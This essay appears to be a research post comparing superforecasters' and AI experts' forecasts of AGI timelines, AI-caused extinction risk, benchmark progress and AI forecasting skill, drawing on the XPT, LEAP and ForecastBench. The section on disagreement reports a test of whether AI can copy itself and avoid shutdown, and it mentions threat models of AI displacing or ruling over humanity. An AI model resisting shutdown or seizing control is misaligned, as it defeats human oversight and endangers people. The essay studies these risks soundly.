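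The LEAP question depends on panelists agreeing that AGI has arrived, which pushes the date later. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a related problem with a different question, which asked what share of future panelists would describe AI progress as rapid. The answer is a forecast of how opinions will divide, so it can't be used as the probability of rapid progress. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that panelists will agree.

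The XPT gives better evidence of a shift. Its "advanced AI" was a much easier milestone than LEAP's AGI, since a system could pass all four tests without being able to do most professional jobs, yet superforecasters gave it a median date of 2060. If the superforecasters in LEAP spread their forecasts over time about as widely as the experts did, they gave the harder milestone a 50% chance by the mid-2050s. A stricter definition should have made the date later, so the change in wording can't explain why it moved earlier, though a change in who answered could.

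LEAP also asked the same people twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts. Both groups changed their views of AI's impact, but the comparison covers only nine months and the question was not directly about AGI. Given this change and the XPT comparison, superforecasters probably expect AGI sooner now than they did in 2023. Reliably estimating the shift in years would require asking largely the same forecasters about the same definition of AGI, and Good Judgment does not appear to have repeated its four questions.

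Even the newer dates are later than Metaculus's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. The Metaculus definition includes robotic abilities that LEAP leaves out, but it doesn't require a system to do long projects or have new scientific insights. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and has long been concerned about AI, adds that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI.

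LEAP's next two waves, from May to July 2026, produced no new AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes and other harms, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits. The forecast of 2047 is therefore several months old. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd also found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had, so the same superforecasters might well give an earlier year today.

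## Superforecasters and experts on catastrophe, and who has been more accurate

Good Judgment's AI project had no separate group of domain experts answering the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's projects include such a group, which makes it easier to see how far superforecasters and experts disagree about catastrophe. Some of the institute's questions also had short deadlines, so it has been able to check the answers to those.

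### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Its 59 questions covered catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with nearer-term topics such as AI test scores and the price of hydrogen.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the institute merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and finally it showed the merged teams what other teams had forecast and why. Participants could revise their forecasts after each discussion.

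Participants can't wait until 2100 to collect a prize for accuracy, so the institute promised prizes for questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. On some long-range questions, it paid people for correctly predicting other participants' answers. These payments encourage people to think about how others reason, but they reward knowing the consensus even when it is wrong.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
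|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and least about nuclear war. People who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile civilization is rather than about AI.

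Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing hastily written notes, slow replies and teammates they knew mostly as anonymous usernames. One participant said elsewhere that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and a superforecaster complained that the organizers had spread people across too many questions to examine any of them thoroughly. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

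Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation: participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the correct answer. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people would be. The difference between their near-term and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would forecast the same way. Their misjudgment of other people's views is harder to explain without bias.

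### Skeptics and concerned experts

In April and May 2023, with funding from Open Philanthropy, the institute tried a longer and more careful discussion, which should have brought the two sides together if shallow discussion had been the main problem. For this study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

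At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this modest narrowing came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

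This study defines catastrophe much more narrowly than Carlsmith does. It counts only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI ruled over billions of powerless people might well meet Carlsmith's definition but would not meet this one. The 0.12% and Good Judgment's 1% are therefore estimates of different risks.

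Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would move their estimates the most. How far any such question can be expected to move an estimate is limited, because a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone at 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would reassure them. If the event happened, they would drop to 6.2%, and if it didn't, they would rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is (0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%), or 25%.

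One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only 1.2 points on average. Progress on ordinary capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were even weaker cruxes.

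The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans on more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

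The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40% from the concerned group. Most of the skeptics were therefore not confident that AI would turn out well, but they expected any disaster to take far longer. This was partly because they started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

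### What has happened since 2022

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, a count that apparently treats each deadline as a separate question. Four of the results concerned AI tests. Three were on benchmarks: MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

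| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did clearly better. They gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this overstates the evidence because the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four results. Together, the results are probably stronger evidence than a single question would provide, but much weaker than four independent ones.

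The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. This looks more like general caution than a specific failure to foresee progress in AI.

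Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Combining forecasts by taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the combined forecasts did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which suit such a rule.

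The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe. It found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. This counts against dismissing the more worried participants as bad forecasters, but it doesn't show that they are right. Forecasting human extinction may require quite different skills from forecasting next year's hydrogen price.

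Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This would favor the superforecasters if the skill carried over to questions about 2100, but nobody has been able to test whether it does. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

### Forecasts of AI's software skills in 2026

The LEAP survey on the course of AI runs monthly, so it can test forecasters more often than a one-off tournament. Its respondents are AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The spring 2026 survey that produced its AGI dates also covered METR's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. An AI model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed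 four times in five on software tasks that take an expert three hours.

The median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts, the reverse of 2022. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts for the longest horizon were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

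All of these forecasts look too low against METR's trend, and forecasters again seem to have done worse than simple extrapolation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's estimate that time horizons have been doubling about every 129 days, with very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. Two doublings from the 1.5 hours in April would give about six hours by the end of the year. Extrapolating from the Mythos result gives eight hours around the end of October 2026, or by mid-December at the slow end of METR's range.

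That is an extrapolation, though, because METR's benchmark has become less able to measure newer models. Metavert reports that, as of October, METR had published no 80% figure for several of them, and reviewers had rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March one model was already at about 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), describes capabilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

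### Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters

In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, superforecasters' median date for AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The institute called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many had chosen an early date because they thought the test favored AI. One superforecaster pointed out that new systems entered every two weeks, so an AI would eventually beat the score by luck.

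ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two types of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics, and market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, a system from the company Cassi AI had edged ahead of them. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's overall score. This means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it, because a noisy comparison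 can hide a real difference.

Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, repeated Hatch's complaint that the human forecasts date from 2024 and added that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little. It also raised the problem of copying, because forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. An independent analysis, *The copier line*, found that no forecaster reliably beat the line in its title on market questions after allowing for 527 simultaneous tests. Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest. If the line represents simply copying the market, as the title suggests, these questions provide little evidence of independent judgment by humans or machines.

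Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten AI "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That lead has almost disappeared, falling from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals then beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points, far too small a margin to rule out luck. Four professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

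The disagreement is now about whether AI is slightly behind or level, at least on short-range questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment warned that another round like the last would repeat its flaws. Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how AI's success declines on less traditional questions.

### Whom to trust on AI risk

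Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, had to decide how much weight to give the superforecasters and the experts when he estimated whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of engineered pandemics. The experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters'. He considered the XPT the best source available because its participants had forecasting records, access to experts and reasons to be accurate. He leaned toward the superforecasters.

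Superforecasters continue to add to their short-range record. In November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported that they had beaten the prediction market Polymarket across 16 races, regardless of who won the undecided Alaska race. But elections are familiar events with plenty of polling, and Clancy was writing about biology. On AI, the superforecasters' record is worse than the experts'.

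Superforecasters are arguably also less self-selected for concern about AI. People who think AI is harmless seldom build careers studying whether it could cause human extinction, and about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But some experts presumably entered the field because they examined the arguments and found them convincing. Superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on questions where expecting little change was often a good strategy.

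The main argument against superforecasters is that they underestimated AI progress, so they may be underestimating its dangers too. Skeptics can reply that superforecasters already expected powerful AI this century and still thought extinction unlikely. This reply only partly succeeds, because superforecasters' estimates of the risk depend on when AGI arrives. In the institute's follow-up survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Raising that survey's 13% chance of AGI by 2070 to 50%, with the other judgments unchanged, would increase the overall extinction risk to roughly 0.55%. Expecting AGI sooner should therefore raise superforecasters' estimates, but would not by itself bring them to the experts' 3%.

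Superforecasters also tend to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and the skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wanted to see AI demonstrate dangerous abilities before they changed their minds. This caution is sensible in most fields, where clever theories often fail, but it works less well for a disaster nobody could recover from, unless warning signs appear early enough to act on.

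Neither group's small probabilities should be taken too literally. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but the XPT did not test this.

The gap matters less for some decisions than it appears to. When the institute asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the major risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. "For us a 1% risk is a high risk," said one of the skeptics in the later study.
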